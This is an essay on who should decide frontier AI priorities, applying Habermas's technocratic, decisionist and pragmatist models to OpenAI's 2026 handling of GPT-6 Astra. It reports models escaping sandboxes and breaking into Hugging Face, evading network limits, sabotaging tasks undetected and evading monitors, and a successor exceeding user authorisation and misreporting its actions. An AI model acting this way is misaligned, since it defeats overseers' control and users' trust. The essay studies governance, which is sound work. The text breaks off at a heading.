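# Public Participation and Expert Delegation in Setting Priorities for Frontier AI

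## What is decided in frontier AI, and who decides it now

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building them. A few companies do most of that work, including OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Their newest models can write software and carry out long tasks on a computer without a person guiding each step. Some can also break into other organisations' systems, and in 2026 a few did so during testing.

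Executives at frontier AI companies currently make most of the decisions about what to build, how fast to build it, how much danger is acceptable, and who gets the result. Safety staff advise them, a board oversees them, and governments set some conditions. The public mostly learns about these decisions after they are made.

Whether that arrangement is bad depends on which decisions specialists can properly make on everyone else's behalf. *Expert delegation* means giving specialists the authority to decide within a mandate set by someone else, as when a patient agrees to an operation and lets the surgeon choose where to cut. *Public participation* means that people who are neither officials nor specialists take part in a decision in ways beyond voting in elections. Reading a company's announcement doesn't count. *Legitimacy* is the quality that gives people reason to accept a decision they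 disagree with. For example, the losing side accepts an election result because it trusts the count. A technically excellent decision can still lack legitimacy if nobody affected by it ever authorised the people who made it.

### Five kinds of decision

*Research priorities* are what a developer or funder chooses to work on, how much it spends on each line of work, and how fast it proceeds. Executives and research leaders set these inside the company, leaving little for outsiders to examine. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a *safety framework*, a company's rules linking dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. It lists dangers the company wants to study further, such as models that deliberately underperform in safety tests, but has no procedure for deciding whether a more autonomous model is worth building. Members of the public can do little more than criticise the direction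 or stop paying for the product.

Executives also decide whether to train a particular model and how quickly to scale it up. The Preparedness Framework restricts these decisions mainly at the highest level of danger. An older promise in OpenAI's Charter goes further. The company said it would stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence first. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of OpenAI's 2025 restructuring, has asked the company to explain what it has done to prepare to keep that promise. Requests like this are roughly the extent of the public's influence over the pace of training.

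A *capability threshold* is a level of dangerous ability at which a safety framework requires stronger safeguards or a halt. OpenAI has set two, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. Both levels rest on a definition of severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI says a bar this high keeps attention on the worst risks, but another body could have set it elsewhere without making a scientific mistake. The company also reserves the right to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection, provided that it announces the change, overall risk does not meaningfully rise, and it stays more protective than the rival. How much danger OpenAI accepts can therefore depend on what its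 competitors do. An internal panel of company leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, approves the scenarios behind each threshold. Where it thinks fit, OpenAI also seeks the views of academics, independent specialists, industry bodies, and the US government and its partners, but it does not list the general public among those it consults.

A *release decision* is the choice whether to make a model available, to whom, and with what restrictions. At OpenAI, the chief executive or a delegate makes it. For major releases, the company has committed to publishing its reasoning and the scope of its testing, with redactions where it considers them necessary. Employees can request a summary of the test results and of the panel's recommendation, but the framework gives outsiders no such right.

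Finally, companies decide how a model should behave, including what it refuses, how candid it is, and whether it stops to ask before going on. They write this down in a *model constitution*, a statement of the principles they train a model to follow. OpenAI calls its own the Model Spec, and on 29 October 2026 it reorganised the document around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. OpenAI conceded that its current models do not yet fully follow the new text. Anyone can read the Model Spec, and companies have run some experiments in asking ordinary people what such a document should contain, but the company still decides what goes in.

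### Who signs off at OpenAI

Before a release, OpenAI's staff run automated tests and compile the results in a Capabilities Report. The Safety Advisory Group reads it and determines whether the model has crossed a threshold, or asks for deeper study first. A Safeguards Report covers the other half: how the harm could come about, how well the protections work, and how much risk remains. The group can then recommend release, ask for more testing, or recommend different conditions. (OpenAI notes that the two reports parallel Anthropic's own safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and that Meta's framework influenced its criteria for which dangers to track. The companies borrow from one another a good deal.)

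This process ends in a recommendation. Under the Preparedness Framework, the chief executive or a delegate makes every final decision, including whether to accept any remaining risk. The company's leadership also appoints the group's members and chair, and it can decide without the group's participation. By the definition above, the group's role is closer to advice than to delegation.

The Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the board, ranks above the chief executive and may reverse a decision. Its authority comes partly from the 20 concessions that the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained when they let OpenAI restructure in 2025. One requires the company's directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide on safety and security. Another gives the committee the power to stop a release. Zico Kolter, its chair,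 testified in court that the committee had twice formally requested a delay, and that its questions had held up other models too. Not For Private Gain doubts that the committee can provide adequate oversight. Its members work part-time, the group found no public evidence that it has dedicated staff, and everyone on the nonprofit's board except Kolter also sits on the board of the company they oversee. The group openly opposes the restructuring, but it also reports Kolter's testimony, which favours OpenAI. The attorneys general's terms are the closest thing to a public mandate in this arrangement, but they govern how the directors must reason and don't set a limit on acceptable risk.

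In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet new legal requirements in California and the European Union. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. So the rules that mattered most in the summer of 2026 were largely ones OpenAI had written for itself.

### GPT-6 Astra, August to November 2026

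In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models under test had escaped their sandbox (the sealed environment meant to contain them) and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Astra, then an unreleased model, was not involved. The incident shows that people far down the organisation can make safety decisions. Not For Private Gain recounts that OpenAI's own responders had connected suspicious activity with the evaluation on 27 June and advised that there was no need to stop it. That part of the account does not mention a chief executive or board committee.

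On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that its model Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A model reaches that threshold if it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems and build working attacks on them with no human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a goal. OpenAI based its statement on a few days of internal tests and on assessments by unnamed experts. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls, and said that government agencies and selected AI safety organisations would test the model. OpenAI had no obvious commercial reason to publish its findings, but it did so without asking for the public's views.

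OpenAI's bigger decision was about pace. On 18 August, it explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning is training by trial and reward, the stage at which models learn to act on their own. OpenAI's largest planned training run stayed on hold. The company reported great cost and delay, and estimated that its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models it monitors. No existing rule had set the length of the pause, and OpenAI wrote that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". OpenAI's people therefore judged how much progress to give up for how much safety, and nobody outside the company had a say in that judgement.

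OpenAI had committed that, if a model reached Critical, it would "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. It had not specified any when it adopted this wording in April 2025, as the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out. It expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. Instead, OpenAI drew up new security requirements during August, restarted the large training run on the 28th, and designated Astra as Critical on 1 September. Not For Private Gain objects that the company improvised its safeguards when it needed them, without having revised the framework since April 2025.

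OpenAI could argue that the August requirements qualify, because the halt applies until the company has "specified" its safeguards and the rule does not require it to do so in the framework itself. That reading seems defensible on the wording, though it fits poorly with the purpose of writing rules in advance. Only OpenAI was in a position to choose between the readings, and it was judging its own conduct.

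The September announcement, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), reports two findings. The first is that Astra had reached Critical, and the evidence for it is strong. Astra scored 100% on a benchmark that tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Because those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious vulnerabilities disclosed more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by experts, it broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the underlying machine.

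The other finding is that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which allowed OpenAI to release it. In tests where attackers tried to trick the model into giving forbidden cyber assistance, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, against 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Other tests, modelled on the Hugging Face incident, tempted the model to attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving its task. Sol did so 56% of the time and Astra never did. These are good results, and refusal is only one of several layers of protection. But the framework gives no figure for judging whether 91.5% is sufficient. It leaves the chief executive or a delegate to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. OpenAI writes "we" throughout and names no committee or individual.

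OpenAI then released Astra on 3 September, with restrictions. The standard version refuses advanced tasks such as writing a proof-of-concept attack, as eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports, and only a small group of testers at first got access for advanced cybersecurity work. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. When testers instructed it to sabotage certain tasks, it could sometimes do so without being detected. OpenAI said it took the trend seriously, but released the model anyway. Six days later it amended the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the technical report that accompanies the model, to stress that a lack of observed failures does not show that the model is reliable across settings. The UK's AI Security Institute, an outside evaluator, found Astra more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks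 in simulation, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.

OpenAI had consulted security people, and in December 2025 it was already planning a "Frontier Risk Council" of experienced cyber defenders, as Coulton (2025) reported in *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose 'High' Risk*. But OpenAI's announcements do not describe any step at which the people who would suffer from a successful attack, such as the patients of a hospital with old software, could say how much risk they would accept in exchange for a better model. Nor do they describe such a step for people who might gain from quicker access, including defenders whose legitimate work the new safeguards would interrupt.

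Later that month OpenAI did the opposite. On 20 September a research model in training got around its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that monitoring raised the alarm after 15 minutes, but the run continued for roughly another two and a half hours. In August OpenAI had said that staff should pause the activity behind the most serious alerts unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. If this was one of those alerts, staff fell far short of that standard. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the company's later account.

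Eight days after the incident, news came that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a successor model that was not involved in the incident and that OpenAI had planned to release in October. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations. It sometimes went beyond what the user had authorised, and it did not always report accurately what it had done. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying, "For anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off." OpenAI had made the model less inclined to give up on difficult tasks, and had to weigh that persistence against the risk of unsafe or unauthorised action.

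Jain said the model did not quite meet a bar for staying within its authorisation and telling users what it had done. This bar is different from the cyber threshold that had governed Astra's release. Setting it meant deciding how a model should behave, and that decision was made as part of a decision about release. The press accounts do not identify the body that formally made it, and they mention no consultation of the users who would have to live with a pushy or timid assistant.

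In November OpenAI was still citing GPT-6.1 Astra as a model it had held back. By then, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model had to pass a safety review before moving from research to internal use, and another before public release. The Safety Advisory Group "may" review the resulting determinations, and the board's safety committee may oversee them. The process has more checks than before, but the same people run them.

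A security researcher can establish whether Astra breaks out of a browser, and it would be absurd to put that to a vote. It is much harder to say what training would qualify someone to decide that a model that can sometimes evade its monitors is safe enough to sell, or that a two-week pause is long enough. OpenAI's staff and executives made both kinds of judgement within a few weeks of each other and announced them all in the same tone. Which of these judgements needed expertise, and which needed a mandate from the people who bear the consequences?

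## Choosing between the technocratic, decisionist and pragmatist models

"The Scientization of Politics and Public Opinion", a 1963 essay by the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas (1929–2026), describes three models of how scientists and politicians share such judgements. It appeared in English in *Toward a rational society* (1970), and people who study scientific advice to governments still use the models. In the *technocratic model*, experts settle the means and, in effect, the ends, and politicians carry out what the experts say the facts require. In the *decisionist model*, political leaders choose the ends themselves and experts supply the means. In the *pragmatist model*, experts and politicians revise ends and means together, in an exchange tied to public discussion.

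Habermas was writing about governments. In frontier AI, the politician's role mostly belongs to an unelected chief executive, so the models need some adjustment before they fit a company.

### Weber's leader and Schelsky's expert

Machiavelli told the prince to pick clever advisers, question them about everything, listen, and then decide for himself. Schenuit (2017), in *Modelle wissenschaftlicher Politikberatung auf dem Prüfstand*, finds a similar view in the sociologist Max Weber, who shaped the decisionist model. Weber strictly separated science from politics and placed the politician above the expert. Experts can tell a minister what a measure would achieve, but the minister decides, by his own values, whether to use their knowledge. Weber held this view because he believed that no science can prove one ultimate value better than another. Research can show that banning a chemical would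 save lives and eliminate jobs, but not how many jobs a life is worth, so somebody has to decide that.

In 1961 another German sociologist, Helmut Schelsky, described the reverse order, in which experts stand above politicians and politics carries out the experts' conclusions. If a city's engineers say that only one bridge design will stand up, the mayor's approval adds very little. But somebody still had to want a bridge there, and the trouble with this model starts roughly with that choice. Schenuit reads Schelsky as pointing to the danger of rule by experts. But according to Honneth's *The Critique of Power*, the "technocracy thesis", a largely conservative position in the debates of the 1960s, affirmed the spread of scientific reason and technocratic rule into more and more of life.

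Habermas attacked that thesis, but he didn't want to return to Weber's model either. In his own model, experts and politicians question each other repeatedly, with neither in charge of the other, and their discussion includes the needs that people express in public.

| | Technocratic | Decisionist | Pragmatist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the ends | Experts, in effect, by stating what the facts require | Political leaders, by their own decision | Politicians and experts, in an exchange that draws on public discussion |
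| Who chooses the means | Experts | Experts offer them, and leaders decide whether to use them | The same exchange, which may send the ends back for revision |
| What the public does | Lives with the result | Elects leaders and can remove them later | Discusses needs and evidence while the decision is still open |
| Where legitimacy comes from | Expert knowledge | The leader's mandate | Reasons that have stood up to public discussion |

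OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra doesn't fit neatly into any of the three models. An executive made the final decision after hearing from experts, as in the decisionist model, but OpenAI announced its judgement about the remaining risk as though it were a test result, as in the technocratic model. The company can't fully claim the legitimacy of either model, because it has neither a mandate from voters nor a measurement that settles how much risk is acceptable.

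### Habermas's argument against the first two

The older technocratic and decisionist models both assume that people can settle ends separately from means. Building on Habermas, Hennen (2012), in *Why do we still need participatory technology assessment?*, calls this separation of facts and values illusory.

New techniques change what people want. Parents hoped for healthy children before prenatal genetic tests existed, but the tests led them to also want to know about particular conditions in the twelfth week, and gave them a choice to make once they knew. If a government had set its goals for maternity care before the tests existed and then asked experts how to achieve them, those goals would have been out of date.

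People's values also determine which techniques they develop. The persistence that caused trouble in GPT-6.1 Astra was presumably there because someone thought users would value it. A politician who asked for "the available means" at that stage would have received options that reflected other people's earlier choices about what was worth building.

If both things are true, each model goes wrong in its own way. Under decisionism, a leader can commit to a goal without learning what it would involve, and the experts who find out have no standing to question it. Schenuit reports that the sociologist Peter Weingart calls this a deficit of rationality and says technocracy has a deficit of legitimacy. Technocrats make value choices inside technical work, where few people will notice them. Hoppe, in *Policy analysis, science, and politics*, recalls that critics of cost-benefit analysis and similar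 methods found politically biased assumptions in them, passed off as technicalities. *The Democratic Control of the Scientific Control of Politics* discusses a related argument from the philosopher Heather Douglas that society can tolerate a science that governs itself or one that has authority over public decisions, but not one that does both, because it would have power without answering to anyone.

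Public discussion has no role in setting priorities under the technocratic or decisionist model. A technocrat thinks there is nothing left to discuss. A decisionist thinks the choice between ultimate values is beyond argument, so the public can only approve or disapprove of the person choosing. In Habermas's pragmatist model, as Hennen summarises it, people should examine their values and needs in the light of what is feasible, what it would cost and whether others could share them, and should judge scientific knowledge in the light of their values. Experts and ministers can't do this alone, because most of the needs in question are other people's.

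Weber's defenders can reasonably reply that the decisionist model allows a minister to ask experts whether a goal is realistic and to change her mind if they say no. Weber thought that science could show someone what he would have to give up to get what he wanted. The remaining disagreement is smaller than one would expect from the models' names. It is about whether a choice of values can be reasoned well or badly, and whether the leader owes the public her reasons. I think Habermas would say that she does, while a strict decisionist would say that she owes them only a result and a chance to vote.

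A technocrat would reply that people often agree on the ends. They agree, for example, that drinking water should be free of cholera, so a city can leave chlorine levels to chemists without much harm to democracy. Habermas's argument is therefore persuasive mainly where the ends are disputed or still forming, as they usually are in frontier AI.

### What an ideal can guide when its conditions are missing

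Habermas conceded, in a passage Hennen quotes, that the "empirical conditions for the application of the pragmatist model are lacking". In his view, experts and politicians were holding on to bureaucratic power, and the public had become an audience there to applaud spectacles. He kept the model as a "regulative idea", a standard that directs people's efforts even though they never fully meet it.

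Habermas (2006) argued that public communication has a legitimating effect only if the media system is independent and there is feedback between informed elites and civil society. In a late essay on the public sphere, he worried that the commercial internet was weakening newspapers while social media drew users into closed, fragmented conversations. He offered this as a conjecture, but if he was right, the conditions have got worse since 1963. Hoppe thinks that managerial argument has also diluted public debate, and that citizens and politicians alike struggle to judge the quality of the ideas on offer.

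The pragmatist model helps a designer decide what to build first. On Hennen's account, it requires that the public and policy makers both have access to the scientific knowledge, and that scientists and politicians respond to what an informed public asks of them. OpenAI's promise to publish its reasoning would provide some of this access, but nothing in its safety framework obliges anyone to answer a member of the public. A reformer who takes Habermas seriously would create that obligation before organising any large consultation.

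The ideal is much less useful for working out who should make a particular decision. Moving towards it in one respect can make things worse if other parts are missing. If a company asks the public about a release but withholds the test results, people take part without being able to make an informed judgement. The company can also then claim public support when answering its critics.

Hennen thinks the model does describe an existing practice, *technology assessment*, or at least what its practitioners are trying to do. Technology assessment is independent research and advice, often for parliaments, on how new technologies will affect society. Many of its institutes invite lay people to hear evidence from experts and write down their conclusions. Critics doubt that such exercises change anything or treat lay views fairly. Hennen, who works in the field, answers that the exercises were always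 meant to provide advice, not to make decisions. Scientific advice rarely has a visible effect on legislation either, and he sees no reason to hold citizens' advice to a higher standard. He also rejects the idea that contact with experts spoils an authentic lay opinion. On a subject like genetic testing, he argues, lay people with no access to expert knowledge would mostly not know what to think and would depend on experts completely.

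This defence seems right about what lay people can contribute, but it protects the pragmatist model by lowering the standard the model has to meet. If the advice isn't binding, a decisionist leader can commission an excellent citizens' panel and still do what she had already planned. Hennen accepts that such panels are relatively non-binding and describes this as a trade-off for their freedom. Whether that trade-off is acceptable depends on whether the leader has to respond to the panel's advice.

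*How Robust Is “Socially Robust Knowledge”?* (Weingart, 2019) raises a deeper objection. Democratic decisions get their legitimacy from votes, and scientific claims get theirs from tested knowledge. Weingart argues that nobody can resolve the conflict between the two, because modern societies keep politics and science as separate systems with different jobs. He examines a well-known attempt to join them, the idea that knowledge should become "socially robust" by being opened to its social context, and finds that its inventors never say clearly what this means. He thinks this vagueness helps explain the idea's popularity, since it lets people believe that the conflict can be resolved.

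His own alternative, the recursive model that Schenuit sets out, keeps the boundary and describes how problems and research results cross it. Scientists or policy makers notice a problem. Politicians then reshape it by their own criteria of relevance and fund research on it, and the results change how everyone sees the original problem. This is a useful description of a research programme, but it gives the public no role at any stage, so it can't replace Habermas's model as an account of how a decision could become legitimate.

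Still, the objection exposes a practical gap in the pragmatist model. Discussion can improve both sides' views without bringing them to agreement. Evaluators may still think an AI system is too dangerous to release, while politicians may still want it released. Someone must then make the decision, and the pragmatist model has no rule for who should make it. More expertise won't necessarily resolve the disagreement. Weingart (1999), in *Scientific expertise and political accountability*, observes that policy makers have used more and more scientific advice without becoming more certain. They keep asking for advice even though it loses authority as they use more of it.

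Hoppe's history of policy analysis also shows that people can set up an institution for the pragmatist exchange and find, some years later, that it has become technocratic. The American political scientist Harold Lasswell, who helped found policy analysis after the Second World War, wanted experts to strengthen citizens' judgement. He followed the philosopher John Dewey, who thought, against doubters such as Walter Lippmann, that ordinary people could take part in public reasoning. But as universities built schools of public policy and governments hired their graduates, the aim became to replace what citizens and politicians knew with something more scientific. An AI company's public-input team could easily change in the same way.

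### What the Swiss cantons show

Fritz Sager, a Swiss political scientist, tried to find out which arrangement produces better policy. He studied alcohol prevention in Switzerland, where the 26 cantons, the member states of the federation, have wide powers and use them very differently. This let him compare governments within one country. Sager (2007), in *Habermas’ Models of Decisionism, Technocracy and Pragmatism in Times of Governance*, concluded that the best arrangement overall was a dominant administration with strong ties to the scientific community.

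Sager's *Verwaltung, Politik und Wissenschaft in der kantonalen Alkoholprävention* (2004), a German-language article on what appears to be the same survey, gives the details. In the summer of 1999 he sent the cantons a 15-page questionnaire, and 21 replied. He split the technocratic model in two, according to whether civil servants or scientists were dominant, and used the cantons' answers to build a score for each model. He measured success in two ways. The first was the breadth of a canton's policy, based on how important it rated 17 instruments such as education, treatment and limits on opening hours. He assumed that a broad mix works better because drinking problems have many causes. The second was whether the respondent agreed that the canton could reach its own goals.

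The table gives the correlations Sager found. A value of 1 means the two things always rise together, −1 means one always falls as the other rises, and 0 means they are unrelated. Sager treated correlations of 0.3 or more in either direction as worth mentioning.

| Who dominates | Breadth of policy | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|
| Civil servants (technocratic) | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Scientists and specialists (technocratic) | 0.19 | 0.39 |
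| Politicians (decisionist) | 0.19 | 0.30 |
| Nobody (pragmatist) | −0.13 | −0.23 |

Only the 0.39 was statistically significant, and only at the lenient 10% level. By Sager's own standard, the pragmatist figures are too weak to be evidence against the model, but they don't support it either. He arrived at his overall winner by combining the two technocratic rows, one strong on breadth and the other on goals. He didn't separately test how cantons with both features performed.

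Sager's interviewees gave a plausible explanation for the result. Successful prevention takes time to show, so politicians have nothing to point to before an election. Voters also feel more pity for a 20-year-old drug addict on the street than for a lonely 50-year-old drinker, which puts alcohol prevention at a further disadvantage. Officials and specialists with enough discretion could do the unpopular work. Something similar probably applies to AI safety, where the best outcome is an attack that never happens. Sager's evidence seems to me a real argument for giving specialists some protection from short-term politics.

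However, the study is a weak test of Habermas's model. A canton scored as pragmatist if its government set the course in close consultation with the administration, parliament influenced the budget but not the content, and research reached politics with a delay. None of these criteria covers public discussion, which Habermas thought indispensable. Research that reached politics quickly counted towards scientific technocracy, although a quick flow between researchers and politicians seems closer to the exchange he wanted. In most cantons, the head of the responsible office filled in the questionnaire, so officials were often judging their own success. Sager didn't measure legitimacy, though he acknowledges that technocratic arrangements raise democratic problems. He calls the study a first step because it covers few cantons, relies on self-reports and compares only two variables at a time.

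### One release decision, decided three ways

Suppose a company has a model that can find unknown flaws in well-defended software and exploit them without help. Its safeguards stop most but not all misuse. Should the company release the model to everyone?

For a fair comparison, all the procedures here use the same forecast, with invented numbers. Over the next year, a general release would lead to 10 serious attacks that wouldn't otherwise happen, six on hospitals and four on large companies. Defenders using the model would prevent 12 attacks, two on hospitals and 10 on large companies.

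Under the technocratic model, a panel of specialists checks the forecast and compares the number of attacks that release would prevent with the number it would cause. Release would prevent 12 and cause 10, so the panel approves it and the minister announces the approval. The panel has counted an attack on a hospital the same as an attack on a large company. If it counted hospital attacks double, because patients may die, release would prevent the equivalent of 14 attacks and cause the equivalent of 16, and the same panel would refuse. Testing the AI model cannot settle how to weight the attacks or how sure the panel should be of its forecast before relying on it. Philosophers call the second question the problem of inductive risk, since the tolerable chance of error depends on how much harm an error would do.

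Under the decisionist model, the minister receives the forecast and chooses. If she cares most about staying ahead of a rival country, she releases the model. If she most fears a hospital shutdown, she holds it back. Specialists then carry out her decision. This is quick, and everyone knows whom to blame, but voters can punish her only at the next election, when they are also judging the rest of her record. She can also extend her authority by how she frames the question. In *Judgment Under Siege*, Jasanoff (2020) gives the example of George Bush, who wanted the stem cell controversy treated as a matter of "ethics", where politicians are accepted as the highest authority, rather than "science". If a company's chief executive makes the choice, it is still quick, but the decision-maker does not answer to voters.

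The pragmatist model begins with the same forecast but lets people challenge it. Hospital technicians explain that they need months to repair old software, so the evaluators go back and test the AI model on that kind of system. Security staff report that some safeguards would block their legitimate work. Members of the public hear both groups and discuss whether a hospital should count for more than a company. Along the way, the question changes from whether everyone should have the AI model to who should get which abilities first and who will pay for the hospitals' repairs.

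They might agree to give the full model to verified defenders at once and delay the general release until hospitals have had time to fix their systems. If this cuts the attacks on hospitals from six to one and changes nothing else, the general release would cause five attacks in total and prevent 12. With hospitals counted double, it would cause the equivalent of six and prevent the equivalent of 14. Either way, the release prevents more attacks than it causes, so people who disagree about how much hospitals matter can still agree on it. This is the kind of gain Habermas had in mind when he wanted ends and means revised together.

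The public may want much less risk than the experts do. Hennen cites a study in which participants in seven citizen panels on genetically modified food wanted tighter regulation than scientists and industry did. A panel on the cyber model could decide that no forecast of this kind is reliable enough and refuse a general release.

Different procedures can also lead to the same answer. OpenAI's restricted release of Astra was close to the compromise above, though the company described no step at which hospitals could have insisted on time for repairs.

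The pragmatist procedure also has serious drawbacks. It takes time, and a rival may release a similar model while the discussion continues. Some of the evidence would help attackers, so the organisers can't publish all of it. These are good reasons not to convene the public for each release, but weaker reasons to exclude it from the earlier work of setting rules on how heavily to weigh harm to hospitals, how long a repair period should last, and how confident the evaluators must be. People can debate these rules before a dangerous model exists, and specialists can apply them quickly when one does.

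For frontier AI, the most workable choice is to set the mandate by the pragmatist model and let experts apply it. Some cases will fall outside any rules written in advance, and some disagreements will remain after discussion. Someone must then decide, as Weber said. The rules should name that person beforehand and require them to publish their reasons, including a reply to what the public asked for.

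## Separating the technical from the political part of a decision

Deciding whether a new model is safe enough to release involves several questions, and specialists can answer only some of them. Before experts can apply a mandate that other people set, someone has to sort these questions. A single sheet of paper is enough to list each question, its answer, and the name of whoever gave it.

| Question | For a model that can break into well-defended software | Can experts settle it? |
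|---|---|---|
| What did the tests measure? | How often the model refused forbidden requests, and under what conditions | Yes |
| How likely is serious harm? | The chance of a serious attack that would not otherwise happen | As an estimate, with a range |
| How bad would it be? | Deaths, days of hospital closure, repair bills | Each one separately, but not how many repair bills equal a death |
| Who bears it? | Patients, small firms, the company's own customers | Mostly, but not whether the split is fair |
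| What level of risk is acceptable? | The highest chance of such an attack that people would accept in return for the benefits | No |
| Who must prove what? | Whether the model stays locked until someone shows it is safe, or goes out unless someone shows it is dangerous | No |

Estimating the likelihood of an attack takes more than measuring how often a model refuses harmful requests. Astra refused 91.5% of the forbidden cyber requests in OpenAI's tests. If each attempt to trick it had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who tried ten times would get through at least once about 59% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, and there are other safeguards besides refusals, so the true figure could be quite different. To estimate the chance of an attack on a hospital, analysts would also need to know how many people would try, how skilled they are, and what they could already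 do without the model. This is still work for experts, but their answer would be a forecast rather than a test result.

Severity thresholds can also contain hidden value judgements. OpenAI's definition of severe harm, which appears in a technical document, puts thousands of deaths or grave injuries in the same category as hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That is a rough judgement about the monetary value of lives.

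The burden of proof decides every case in which the evidence is unclear, but people often forget it. In August 2026 OpenAI paused some work because it could not rule out that Astra had reached its Critical threshold. In effect, it required evidence of safety. If it had required evidence of danger instead, the same few days of tests could have let the work continue. The test data give no reason to prefer either rule.

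When it is unclear whether a question is technical or political, a rough check is whether two competent specialists with the same data but different politics would give the same answer. If they would, the question is technical.

### How the acceptable risk depends on the stakes

Suppose that release brings a benefit B if no disaster follows and a loss L if one does, while holding the model back brings neither. Let p be the probability of disaster. On average, release is then worth

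(1 − p) × B − p × L

This is above zero when B is greater than p × (B + L), so release is worthwhile only when p is below B/(B + L).

This sum applies the Bayes criterion, under which people should choose the action with the higher expected value. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, illustrates it with a skater deciding whether to trust the ice on a lake. The skater thinks the ice is four times as likely to hold as to break, and would dislike a dunking as much as he would enjoy an afternoon's skating. B and L are equal, so the limit is 50%. He puts the risk at only 20%, so he should skate. If a dunking were nine times as bad, the limit would fall to 10%, and he should stay on the shore even though his opinion of the ice had not changed.

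The possible loss from a frontier model may be far larger than the benefit. The table uses B = 1 and a hypothetical expert estimate of 0.5% for the probability of disaster.

| Size of L compared with B | Highest acceptable probability | Average value of release at a 0.5% risk |
|---|---|---|
| 99 times | 1% | +0.5 |
| 199 times | 0.5% | 0 |
| 999 times | 0.1% | −4 |

Someone who thinks the disaster would be 99 times as bad as the benefit is good should release the model, while someone who agrees on every fact about the model but thinks the disaster would be 999 times as bad should refuse. More testing could change the estimated 0.5% chance of disaster, but it can't measure this ratio, which depends on how much people care about a closed emergency ward compared with quicker software repairs.

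The ratio also depends on whose gains and losses count. Suppose L is 99 times B for society as a whole, but the company would get all of the benefit and bear only a tenth of the loss. The company's own ratio is then 9.9, and its limit is about 9.2%, roughly nine times the limit for society. An honest company could make this error by counting only its own gains and losses.

The sum doesn't account for the possible downsides of holding a model back, or for the part of the benefit and loss that will happen anyway if a rival is about to release something similar. Jeffrey's version accounts for both, because it needs only the difference between the results of the two actions.

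A more basic problem is that the sum uses averages. The statistician Abraham Wald proposed a different rule for cases where nobody can justify a probability. Under his minimax criterion, people choose the option whose worst result is least bad. With the stakes above, a model that could cause a disaster would not be released, however small the chance. Jeffrey thought this far too cautious as a general policy, but he conceded that following it would sometimes be wise and that nobody had explained when. Specialists can do the calculation under either rule, but they can't use it to choose between the rules.

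### Value judgements inside the evidence

The procedure so far treats the measurements as purely technical. In *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientific work involves values too. Evidence never fully proves a scientific hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We would want to be very sure that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of a poison, but much less sure that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. The scientist therefore has to make an ethical judgement as part of the scientific work. Philosophers call this the argument from inductive risk.

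Rudner wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists wanted to be that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction. He also wondered whether anyone had framed the question as a probability and, if they settled on one, why they chose it. Seventy years later, outsiders could ask an AI company the same questions.

Heather Douglas argues in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science* that values enter scientific work well before the last step, when scientists announce a conclusion. Her example is a study completed in 1978, in which researchers gave rats one of three doses of dioxin, an industrial pollutant, or none. After two years they killed the rats and examined slides of their livers for tumours. Over the next 14 years, three other groups looked at the same slides and reached different conclusions about how many rats had liver cancer.

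The experts disagreed about the data itself. Calling too many doubtful slides cancerous makes dioxin look more dangerous than it is and leads to needless regulation, while calling too few cancerous exposes people to a poison. Douglas argues that when a slide is ambiguous, the scientist has to consider which mistake would be worse. An industry-sponsored re-evaluation of the slides helped weaken water standards in Maine.

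Regulators often separate risk assessment, which they leave to scientists, from risk management, which they treat as political. *The Use of Science in Policy-Making*, a study of the dioxin research, concludes that even the assessment cannot claim to be free of values. If so, the rough check with two specialists fails in the cases where people most need it, because specialists looking at the same slides don't have the same data until they have decided what counts as a tumour.

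### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

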